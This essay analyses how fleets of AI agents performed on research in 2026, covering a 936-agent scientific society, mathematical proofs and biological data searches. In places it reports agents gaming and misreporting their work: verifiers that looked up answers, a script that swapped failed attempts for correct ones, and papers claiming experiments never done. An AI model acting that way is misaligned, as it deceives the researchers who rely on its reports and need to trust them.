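More hardware brings the easy gains sooner. When METR gave its agents four machines instead of one, they used up their inference budget about twice as fast and seemed slightly more ambitious in their experiments. Nobody has published a run with hundreds of equal agents on the speedrun, so a large fleet could still produce surprising results. On present evidence, though, an actor with 300 agents should put a handful on any one training program and spread the rest over programs that nobody has tuned yet. A developer with 200,000 agents would also run out of easy gains on a small model, but it would have the resources to test ideas on large ones.

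## 936 agents in 35 laboratories

Most research, unlike the speedrun, doesn't give an agent a single number to improve, and a large part of the work is choosing a question worth answering. A total of 936 agents tried this more open kind of research in public in the second half of 2026. *A Society of AI Scientists*, published on November 19 by Ahmad, Schmidgall and 41 co-authors, describes the experiment.

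### How the society worked

The experiment ran for twelve weeks from mid-August, according to the Hebrew article *936 AI Agents Ran Their Own Scientific Community for Three Months* (Blizovsky, 2026). It grew from one laboratory to five and then to 35, according to *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026). Each laboratory had human operators, who provided hardware, a budget and research topics but had to leave the coding, debugging and editing to the agents. The agents therefore chose their own questions only within topics that people had picked.

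About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. They posted 936 studies to a shared preprint server, a website for papers that no journal has reviewed yet, and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they created. Most experiments trained or examined open-weight language models with at most 14 billion parameters. Blizovsky adds that others dealt with solar physics or checked medical studies. Each study came with code, raw data and a record of which experiment produced each number.

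### Correct numbers, doubtful conclusions

The agents developed some good habits that no one had imposed. Maier reports that in the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims, 32 times in all. Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited them just as often. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Agents also audited one another's work by recomputing the main findings from the saved output files, and they reproduced every claim they tested.

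These audits are good evidence that the agents calculated and copied their numbers correctly, but weaker evidence that the experiments measured what they were reported to measure. In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal, and its agent editor read the code behind three submissions. Within 15 minutes it had found a serious fault in each. One paper's verifier looked up the answers, another's prompt contained the functions that the model had to find, and a script in the third replaced failed attempts with correct ones. Recomputing the three papers' results from the saved files would probably have confirmed them.

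The agents were even weaker at interpreting results. In 68% of 552 abstracts reporting null results, meaning that a test found no statistically significant effect, they treated the result as proof that no effect existed. But a small test can easily miss a real effect. Suppose a new method raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 65%, and each version answers a different set of 100 questions. The difference would reach the usual threshold for significance only about one time in nine. The other eight times, an agent that interpreted null results this way would wrongly report that the method doesn't work.

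Agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. They once plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a service returns when it receives too many requests, as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

Agents did much worse on a stricter test in another study. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists for 15 unpublished directions that would follow up existing papers, then had each of nine agents write a paper on every direction. None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or contradicted the recorded evidence. The society's audits had checked headline numbers, while this check also covered whether the agents had done the work they described.

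*Beyond fabrication* (2026) explains that the check is harsh because a paper fails if it fails a single item. GPT-6-Astra judged the papers and also had the best record of the models tested, with 11 passes out of 15, so it may have favoured its own work. Still, the open-weight models in the test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, never passed, which is a warning for anyone planning to run 300 copies of a downloaded model.

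### Agents as reviewers of agents

The society's journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. Most human reviewers would need hours to write one. But the reviews did little to distinguish broken papers from corrected ones. Referees that could read only the text of a paper caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions disclosed the limitation. If half of all submissions were broken, an objection from such a referee would raise the probability that a paper was broken from 50% to 52%.

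Ahmad and colleagues ran a simpler test that gave the same impression. They tried 21 set-ups of text-only judges on papers with scrambled words, and all 21 failed.

Review became useful when agents ran code to test what the referees claimed. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. About half of the major criticisms (77 of 156) and a fifth of the minor ones (24 of 120) were serious enough to overturn a paper's main conclusion. So the referees were fairly good at suggesting possible problems, and running the scripts showed which ones were real. Anyone with a few hundred agents should probably give reviewers the code, the data and some computing power, even if this costs far more than four cents.

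Running code doesn't remove blind spots that authors and reviewers share, and many of the society's agents came from the same model families. MoltJournal, another preprint server for agents, draws reviewers from different families where possible to reduce this problem (Torres 2026, *No. 036*). This will only partly help, because different models also tend to make the same mistakes.

### Two comparisons with human research

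Ahmad and colleagues first compared 202 agent studies with matched human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models rated the full texts on a ten-point scale, with authorship hidden.

| Quality | Agents' average lead over people |
| --- | --- |
| Claims that match the evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
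| Novelty | −0.39 |

The raters were text-only judges, the kind that had failed on scrambled papers, so they may have rewarded careful wording as much as careful work. The agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories scored slightly below the human preprints. The difference wasn't significant, though that doesn't prove the papers were equally good. These results suggest that the first laboratory's procedure mattered more than the number of agents, although that laboratory may also have had better topics or operators.

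Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the agents introduced far fewer novel concepts than people. The ratings show only a small gap in novelty. The large gap comes from a second comparison, which covered research on teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones, known as continual learning. Ahmad and colleagues compared the agents' 125 core studies on this topic, their largest, with 166 papers accepted at major conferences in 2025 and 2026. Of the human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, a phenomenon or a benchmark, compared with 20% of the agent studies. In addition, 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agent studies included a fix that beat the strongest existing method.

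But conferences choose papers largely for being new and for beating existing methods. Suppose they accept one submission in four. If no rejected paper contained anything new or beat the strongest method, 22.5% of all submissions would contain something new and 19% would beat the strongest method, compared with 20% and 11% for the agents. Many rejected papers do propose new methods, so the real gap is surely larger. On the other hand, people also abandon projects before submitting them. The inventor of Paired Head Attention tried about 30 ideas on the speedrun to find one that worked, and an agent in the society could have published the other 29 as negative results.

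Selection is a less convincing explanation for what the agents did with their findings. Most of their studies only diagnosed a problem in a test the agents had built themselves. When agents and people asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others in the field could use. Chains of citations among the agents' studies were also no longer than expected by chance. The 936 studies were therefore closer to many small projects than to one large one, and adding agents does little to deepen research if later studies don't build on earlier ones.

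### Why agents crowd around a leader

In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leader and explored less. This can happen even if every agent makes a sensible choice. Suppose eight methods are equally good and each gets one noisy test. One will score highest by luck. If all the agents then work on that method, none of them retests the other seven, and the group never finds out that the lead was luck.

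Smaller teams show the same pattern. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents fine-tuning a language model all chose the same main source of training data within an hour, and none of them ran a controlled comparison with another source. They looked at only 43 of the 447 data sets available. Better models may not prevent this. *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (2026) found that agents with stronger reasoning converged on the paths that looked most informative, which reduced the variety of their search and the benefit of communicating.

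It is less clear how much crowding hurts the results. In *The Weight of Teamwork* (2026), agents searching for scientific laws produced a median of 8.5 distinct formulas when working independently, while communicating teams produced between 2 and 7, depending on who could talk to whom. But an exploratory analysis did not support the idea that this loss of variety explained how well the teams did. And sharing helped Meta's eight agents on Kaggle.

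One possible remedy is to delay the exchange of results. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a population of some ten thousand agents whose laboratories compete for computing power with written proposals and present results at periodic conferences. The time between conferences lets different approaches develop before everyone sees which is ahead. One laboratory reported a way to train language models to the same quality with about 30% less compute, but the laboratories that tested the underlying claim disagree about it. Asaria and colleagues haven't yet compared this arrangement with an unorganized fleet on the same budget, but they cite an experiment with 16 agents in which principal investigators, review panels and reputations led to better and more novel findings than independent work.

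### Six agents with a good question

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) tested a much smaller group in an environment called Station. Its six agents ran on models from three developers and had no internet access. They chose their own lines of research, ran experiments and wrote papers for one another.

Du and Chung took the main research questions from three papers that a leading machine-learning conference had selected for talks. They gave the agents each question and the materials for the experiments, but withheld the findings. They split each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts and counted how many the agents' final report recovered with supporting evidence. Two other systems, in which a central program or agent directs the work, received about as much experiment time or more.

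| Research question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2, best version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does a game-playing network make internal plans? | 76% | 6% | 19% |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70% | 33% | 37% |
| How do recurrent networks remember and forget? | 42% | 7% | 11% |

Station's average was 62.7%. Some of the models might have been trained on the papers, although they gave few of the findings when asked directly. The agents did well on basic observations and badly on explanations that required several steps. For instance, they found signs of planning in the game-playing network but missed that it plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from their targets at the same time.

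To keep agents from changing course too soon, Station has a supervising agent that holds each of the others to its chosen direction for at least 60 rounds. Every 50 rounds, the agents also have to assess their own work as an outside expert would. Without these two rules, recovery on the planning question fell from 76% to 58%. That is still far above the other systems, so most of Station's lead must come from something else, perhaps the mix of models.

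The agents had recovered 61.2% of the findings after 100 of the 300 rounds, and the other 200 rounds added almost nothing. Someone with 300 agents might therefore do better to run 50 Stations on 50 questions than to put all of them on one question.

People would have to supply those questions. The comparison with the larger society makes Station look better than it should, because Station's agents began with questions that had already led to excellent papers and with the experiments half prepared. The agents were much worse at choosing questions themselves. One of the planning paper's authors rated 24 of their proposals that went beyond the paper's findings, and gave 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly for dwelling on minor details.

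Even so, the six agents made at least one discovery that appears to be new. It concerns subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a preference, such as a liking for cats, to a second model through training data containing only numbers. In one set-up, this transfer fails when training adjusts all of the second model's layers. The agents found that adjusting only the early layers restores it. The second model then named cats 30% of the time, up from 6% before training. Du and Chung repeated the experiment with four other animals, and it worked for all of them.

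### What 936 studies were worth

Nobody timed people on the same studies, so the speed-up is unknown. Fifty people work about 3,000 days between them in twelve weeks. The 936 studies would match that if each saved a researcher 3.2 days, or 4.2 days if a person then spent a day checking each study.

Whether the studies were worth that much depends on guesses. If a person would need ten working days for a small study of this kind and half of the agents' studies hold up, the society did the work of about 62 people, after subtracting a day of checking for every study. If only the 20% that introduced something new count, it did the work of about 16. A fleet of 300 agents producing at the same rate would do the work of 20 people in the first case and 5 in the second, not counting the cost of the operators and chips.

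A day of checking may be too little. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) estimated in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that they would need months to fully review what their swarms had produced within weeks. The higher figure is more plausible for an actor who needs replications and error checks, which other agents can partly verify by running code. For an actor who needs new methods, even the estimate of five people may be too high, because a good team would have chosen better questions.

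## Sixty, one hundred and ten thousand agents on open problems in mathematics

The society of 936 agents did worst at choosing good questions and at telling sound results from flawed ones. Famous open problems in mathematics largely avoid both difficulties. Mathematicians chose the questions long ago, and a computer can check an answer once somebody has written it in Lean, a programming language for proofs. People only have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they meant. In the second half of 2026, groups of agents of very different sizes solved such problems.

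### Sixty agents and the zeta function

The Riemann zeta function describes how the prime numbers are distributed. It equals zero at infinitely many points. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all of these zeros lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Mathematicians couldn't prove this, but by 2020 they had shown that at least about 42% of the zeros lie on the line.

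Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who isn't a mathematician, had asked it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. In the first session, Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and one copy of Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 others. Sumner's messages were mostly encouragement. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens (the word fragments a model writes).

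The first session had many more agents than the second. According to Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude compiled from its own logs, about 1,000 short-lived agents proposed and criticised ideas, leaving a list of 106 that survived. The coordinating copy concluded that every idea on the list was a known theorem, a restatement of the hypothesis, a finite numerical check or close to a tautology. It gave the list to the later agents as ideas not to repeat, and nothing in the final proof came from the list.

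The account also sorts the 60 agents of the second session by what they turned out to be for.

| Contribution | Agents |
| --- | --- |
| Found the key ideas | 2 |
| Supplied background or refinements for the paper | 6 |
| Produced other results and tools | 7 |
| Tried other routes, without success | 30 |
| Checked claims | 13 |
| Searched the literature or wrote the paper | 2 |

The first key idea in the proof uses a matrix, a square table of numbers, that mathematicians can describe in terms of either the zeros or the primes. Roughly, each zero on the line gives the matrix one positive eigenvalue (a number that measures how much the matrix stretches a particular direction), and each pair of zeros off the line gives it one positive and one negative eigenvalue. Calculations with the primes show that there are at least three quarters as many positive eigenvalues as zeros. If a share x of the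 zeros lies on the line, there are at most x + (1−x)/2 positive eigenvalues per zero. For that to reach three quarters, x must be at least one half.

Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) reports that an agent called E2 found this argument in three hours and 34 minutes. Its instructions were to count negative eigenvalues, but it found none and turned to the positive ones. A second agent then found a sharper inequality that gave two thirds, and a supporting agent's refinement raised this to 67.2%.

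### Seven hours out of thirty-eight

The second agent could not start until it had E2's result, and then ran for a little over three hours. The two decisive runs therefore took about seven of the 38 hours the session needed to produce a finished draft, and extra agents could not have shortened those seven hours.

Better coordination could have saved some of the rest. E2's instructions built on an obstacle that an earlier agent had reported, but the coordinator did nothing with that report for twelve hours and returned to it only after Sumner asked for more ideas. If the 58 agents that ran had worked as long as E2 on average, the session would have taken about 200 agent-hours. 300 agents could supply that in 40 minutes, long before E2 had finished.

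Checking took more agents than finding the key ideas did. When E2 reported its result, the coordinator responded, "my prior is that it's wrong", and sent three referees to attack different parts of the proof. They found one real gap and a way to repair it. A later referee was at least 99% confident in the new inequality but only about 40% confident in the full two-thirds result. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians then studied the proof, Claude helped write it in Lean, and the computer check removed the remaining doubt. Gusev and Bernal Neira add that an independent proof by a different method later reached the same bounds.

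The agents reached a result that people had not, but nobody timed a human team on the same problem, so no speed-up can be calculated. The main ideas were already published in a paper from 2000 and a more recent series by four mathematicians, and the agents combined them in a way that the experts had missed. The mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the approach offers no route to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

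Claude's work was also cheap. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculates that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million. At that price, Claude's 31 million tokens would cost about $1,550, not counting the text the agents read. Ten hours of a researcher's time at $150 an hour would cost about the same.

### One hundred agents, then ten thousand

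The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The Euler equations are a simpler version that leaves out viscosity, a fluid's internal friction. For both, mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. The question has an unforced version, in which the fluid moves by itself, and a forced version, in which a smooth outside force may push it. The Navier–Stokes question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a reward of $1 million.

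OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company set agents to work on all the open Millennium problems on 1 September. The agents ran on an internal model that had been in training for only four days but was already far stronger than its predecessors. Other agents tried easier problems, and nearly 100 of them proved in about 50 hours that solutions to the unforced Euler equations can blow up. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. About 10,000 agents proved that a fluid can blow up under a smooth force, which settles two of the prize problem's four official versions. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

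| | Unforced Euler | Forced Navier–Stokes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | Nearly 100 | About 10,000 |
| Time | About 50 hours | 88 hours |
| Agent-hours, at most | 5,000 | 880,000 |
| Output tokens | Not published | About 130 billion |
| Help from earlier runs | None reported | The Euler solution and the best ideas of other groups |

The larger effort took up to 176 times as many agent-hours as the Euler group. The true ratio is probably lower, because the 88 hours began when the first agents started, and about 50 of those hours went to the Euler proof. Any agents that joined after that proof worked for at most about 38 hours. If the group grew to 10,000 only then, it used closer to 380,000 agent-hours, or about 76 times as many as the Euler group.

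Neither ratio shows how much the extra agents helped. The two problems differ in viscosity, which works against a blow-up, and in the outside force, which makes one easier to arrange. OpenAI also switched the agents to a further-trained model during the run, gave the large group the small group's Euler solution, and used its coding agent Codex to collect useful ideas from every group and pass them on. A fair test would have put 100 agents on Navier–Stokes with the same model and hints, and nobody has reported doing that.

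Simple arithmetic still puts an upper limit on the large fleet's advantage. A fleet of 300 could imitate 10,000 agents by taking turns, with each agent doing the work of 33, which would turn the 88 hours into about four months. This is the worst case because it repeats every duplicated idea and dead end of the original run. So with the same model and enough money, 300 agents would have finished at most about four months later, on a problem that had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI needed fewer than 300 agents for the Euler problem.

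Money is the harder part for a small actor. At GPT-6 Astra's list price, 130 billion output tokens cost $6.5 million, enough to pay about 20 researchers for a year. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside guess that OpenAI itself spent about $1 million. Having 300 agents repeat the whole run by working in turns wouldn't lower the cost, because they would write just as many tokens.

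### Two mathematicians and a year of work

Part of the agents' approach came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. Over several years, they had developed a way to build flows that blow up, which Martínez-Zoroa began in a 2021 doctoral dissertation. According to the mathematician Tao (2026), they start with a smooth flow and repeatedly add small, rapidly varying corrections. The slower motion amplifies each correction exponentially until it dominates, and then the next one takes over. By 2023, this method had produced a blow-up in a version of the Euler equations, but only with a rough outside force. The remaining task was to make the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa are the heroes of the story.

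Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, took up this task as a private collaboration. They worked with Claude and Codex for about a year, and progress was slow for most of that time. On 15 August 2026, they obtained a blow-up with a smooth force for the Euler equations. A week later they had checked the proof in Lean. They have not published how many agents they used.

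Buckmaster and Alpöge solved the forced Euler problem, while OpenAI's agents solved the unforced one, so the ratio of the pair's year to OpenAI's 50 hours, well over 100, is not a reliable measure of the speed-up. The pair also had weaker models for much of the year, and the better ones released that summer may explain why their work suddenly sped up. Buckmaster thought the important point was that a mathematician and a language model could now do all this in a month.

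OpenAI also had a hint, since it started its effort after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour was wrong about what Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved, but it made a very expensive attempt look worthwhile. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour of a flaw can be enough for someone with agents to find it.

Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about whether the company had more than a rumour. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from his and Alpöge's work, and whether the drafts they had put into Codex played a part. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that he also alleged Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed as an author because Alpöge works for a competitor. Bubeck denied using the pair's prompts or proofs. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims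 blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, he said that OpenAI's Euler proof works by totally different means, although its Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI recognizes the pair's priority on forced Euler. It considers it unlikely that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but can't rule it out.

### The Riemann hypothesis

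On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*), and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. Nobody can yet read it as ordinary mathematics. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages (Romero 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

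*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's letter at length. The letter's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge chose to start by combining two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and he steered Claude to the right version of the real problem. He writes that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

The work took one expert and an unknown number of agents about six weeks. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much computing power the agents used. The length of the proof gives a rough minimum. At ten tokens a line, the Lean code alone comes to 170 million tokens, more than five times what Claude used for the zeta bound. A few dozen agents could write that much in six weeks, and several thousand could do it in much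 less time, so the length is little help in estimating how many agents there were.

On the same day, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. Many mathematicians regard the unforced case as the real version of the problem. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the 79-page paper depends on a numerical calculation that they had not yet released. They and Matei Coiculescu also wrote a readable proof for the unforced Euler equations and checked it in Lean (Tao, 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). All of this work relied heavily on AI.

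### A stronger model or a larger fleet

A proof needs a single chain of ideas that works. When a reliable check can identify that chain, extra copies of a model help only until one of them finds it. This favours a few strong agents over many weak ones, and most of the evidence supports this. Two agents out of 60 found the ideas behind the zeta bound, after 1,000 short-lived agents had contributed nothing to it. Fewer than 100 agents settled the unforced Euler problem.

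The rare-insight formula can also be applied to the zeta session. About 45 of its agents did research of some kind, and one approach succeeded. If each attempt has a 1 in 45 chance, then 60 attempts succeed about 74% of the time and 300 attempts more than 99% of the time. Increasing the number to 10,000 would add less than one percentage point. The estimate of 1 in 45 is probably too high, because Anthropic probably wouldn't have written up a session that found nothing. The attempts were also not independent, since E2 built on what earlier agents had reported. If 300 agents had all started in the first minute, they would have had no earlier reports to build on, and all of them might have failed.

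Another result, on the Jacobian conjecture, may have taken even fewer agents. The conjecture concerned when one system of polynomial formulas can be undone by another. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Claude Fable 5 was working on it for Alpöge during the World Cup final on 19 July. It found a counterexample. The article doesn't give the number of agents or tokens, but the search apparently didn't take long.

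The quality of the model probably mattered more than the number of agents. OpenAI launched its effort partly because its new model had suddenly become much better, and Anthropic used an unreleased model for the zeta bound. Buckmaster and Alpöge worked with models that anyone could pay to use, and they had a hard year until those models improved. None of these results came from an open-weight model. An actor that can run 300 copies of a downloaded model has enough agents for problems of this kind, but the agents may not be good enough.

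Navier–Stokes is the best argument for a very large fleet. It was the hardest problem agents had solved by September, and a fleet of 10,000 solved it. Different groups of agents explored different approaches, which might have taken a small fleet months. Two months later, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved the stronger result with no reported fleet of that size, but by then they could study OpenAI's published proof, and how much computing power they used is unknown. The evidence shows that 10,000 agents were enough in September, but not whether 300 would have been.

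Large fleets have a clearer use after somebody has found a proof. According to Anthropic, a team of Claude agents working in parallel translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in eleven days. People wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities. This work is easy to divide because the agents can state hundreds of intermediate results in advance, prove them separately and have Lean check each one. The number of agents should matter much more here than in the search for a new idea.

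### The attempts that nobody hears about

Companies announce the problems their agents solve and rarely list the ones they don't. This can make a small group of agents look far more reliable than it is. Suppose 100 teams each put 60 agents on a different famous problem, and each team has a 2% chance of success. There is an 87% chance that at least one team succeeds. If one does, readers hear that 60 agents solved a famous problem, but not about the teams that failed.

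OpenAI's figures include some of this hidden effort. Its agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they attempted, of which 130 billion went into Navier–Stokes. Some of the other 170 billion went into the Euler proof. The rest went into other problems, including the other Millennium problems, and OpenAI announced no solution to any of those at the time. Weeks later, in October, the company released 706 significant results at once, according to Williams. That is a remarkable number, but calculating a success rate would require knowing how many problems the agents tried.

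*200 AI attempts at the Riemann Hypothesis. Zero proofs. Surprisingly interesting* (2026) describes a much smaller project, in which a single agent worked through more than 200 research cycles in six months. As of May, about half a year before Alpöge and Claude succeeded, it had made no progress towards a proof. The two efforts differed in their models, their human guidance and probably their computing power, so the failure doesn't show that one agent is too few.

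The success rate is known for AlphaEvolve, an older AI system that Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried on 67 mathematical problems in 2025. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert in the right area might have got any one of the results in a few months. If that means three months, the 23 improvements amount to almost six years of expert work.

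These were small improvements, not famous theorems, but they suggest that a modest fleet would do better working on many problems than on one great problem. A team that spreads 300 agents over 60 or 70 problems doesn't have to guess which ones the agents can make progress on, and running the proof checker on all of them takes little compute.

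## Biological searches and theory papers: when checking takes longer than producing

Mathematics suits large numbers of agents partly because a proof checker can test their work quickly. Biology has no such program, so a claim about an enzyme needs a laboratory test. A theory paper usually needs a reader who knows the field. In three projects from the second half of 2026, agents finished their part quickly and left people with work that takes much longer.

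### An enzyme system with no known function

CRISPR began as a curiosity, an unusual pattern of repeated DNA in certain bacteria, and became the basis of gene editing. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic set up a biology group with its own laboratory to see whether AI could find more curiosities like it. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced one of the group's first results in September.

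About 950 copies of Claude searched DNA databases for 21 hours, according to *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026). They were looking for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that they found 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed these to 20 for further study. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) says that one agent spotted an array of DNA repeats by eye, which led to the new system.

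In early October, nobody at Anthropic knew what the enzyme system does. In *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, Bassi (2026) calls the work a major advance anyway, because the AI did it mostly on its own, but notes that the system may have no use. Learning what it does may take years. Biologists first noticed CRISPR's repeats in 1987 and needed another twenty years to show by experiment that bacteria use them to fight viruses.

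It is also unclear whether the discovery was new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told reporters that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Hunt reports that Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people guided the search. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't access them. A human team seems to have reached the same result, so the result isn't one that only a fleet could find. It is unknown how long the Copenhagen team needed.

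A rough calculation shows how much laboratory time matters. If all 950 agents ran for the full 21 hours, they used about 20,000 agent-hours. Fifty people would need about ten weeks to do the same work, assuming a person gets as much done in an hour as an agent. The table then adds the laboratory work needed to find out what the enzyme does, using guesses of 60 days and a year.

| Who searches | Search alone | With 60 days in the laboratory | With a year in the laboratory |
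| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 people | 70 days | 130 days | 435 days |
| 300 agents | 3 days | 63 days | 368 days |
| 950 agents | 21 hours | 61 days | 366 days |
| 200,000 agents | 6 minutes | 60 days | 365 days |

On the search alone, 300 agents are 25 times as fast as 50 people. If laboratory work adds 60 days, the agents are twice as fast overall, and if it adds a year, they are less than 20% faster. The large developer finishes about three days before the small actor in both cases.

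Agents can shorten the laboratory stage by choosing better candidates, but the quality of their choices still varies. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two Claude models designed proteins for 15 targets with little human help. More than 20% of the designs worked, which is impressive, but the success rate for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%. Laboratory tests were needed to find out which targets had high rates and which had low ones.

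### Mouse brains in 32 minutes

In October, OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* announced a study with the biotechnology company PerturbAI and the institute Scripps Research. OpenAI's agents worked on existing data. *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq* (Wigdor, Rohani and colleagues, 2026) describes disrupting 1,947 disease-associated genes in mouse brains and measuring the effects in more than 7.7 million cells. This took 74 mice, according to *PerturbAI emerges from stealth with an atlas full of data* (Orelli, 2026). PerturbAI needed several months to generate the data, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (凤凰网, 2026).

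The agents, 1,946 copies of OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, then spent 32 minutes examining how cells had responded to each disruption, searching the scientific literature for related findings, and proposing mechanisms. The system combined their reports into a searchable atlas that connects genes, cell responses and published studies.

The researchers estimated that one person working gene by gene would need several months to a year. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) explains that they assumed a time for each gene and each paper rather than timing anyone. A working year of 2,000 hours is about one hour per gene, which is plausible for a quick review. At that pace, 50 people would finish in a week.

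The agents used about 1,040 agent-hours, so 300 agents would need about three and a half hours. That is much faster than a team of 50, but it saves less than a week on a project that had already taken months of laboratory work and needs more.

Experts compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which came from the large group and which from a single agent. They judged the reports' novelty, evidence, confidence and priority for further study. In 60 judgments, they preferred the group's report 45 times and the single agent's 10 times, with five ties. On the largest workload, the group cited more than 700 sources and the single agent cited 11.

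This shows that 1,946 agents wrote more convincing reports than one, which is a weak test. A single agent would have to run for 43 days to match the group's total agent-hours, and one that cites 11 sources probably ran for much less time. The comparison is therefore little help in determining whether dividing the work made it better or whether the group just did more of it. The experts rated how persuasive the explanations were, and nobody yet knows how many are true.

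One of the leads concerns Dctn1, a gene linked to Perry syndrome, a rare brain disease. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026) reports that disrupting Dctn1 coincided with stronger activity in genes involved in making cholesterol. GPT-Rosalind suggested that faulty cholesterol transport might contribute to the disease. Researchers would need an experiment to tell whether the cholesterol change causes damage, results from it, or is unrelated.

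### Why these searches divide so well

An agent can examine one gene without waiting for the results on another. The data were complete before the agents started, and only combining the reports had to wait until the end, so the serial share in Amdahl's law is tiny. DNA databases divide in the same way, since each agent can take its own set of sequences. But the mouse data cover only 1,947 genes. Without a way to divide the work on a single gene, most of a 200,000-agent fleet would have had little to do.

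Dividing the work also makes mistakes harder to notice, because nobody reads everything that 2,000 agents retrieve. Laura Luebbert and colleagues tested AI agents on 120 requests for virus sequences from a public database. The systems' average accuracy ranged from 17% to 91%. When they gave one older model the same request for Ebola sequences three times, it returned 106, 15 and 5 of the 266 it should have found. An evolutionary tree built from one of these incomplete sets placed the origin of the 2014 epidemic in 1922.

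Luebbert's team addressed the problem by writing an ordinary program that retrieves the sequences the same way every time. With it, every agent scored above 90% and the best reached 99.7%. The differences between models also became much smaller, which helps anyone who has to use a cheaper one.

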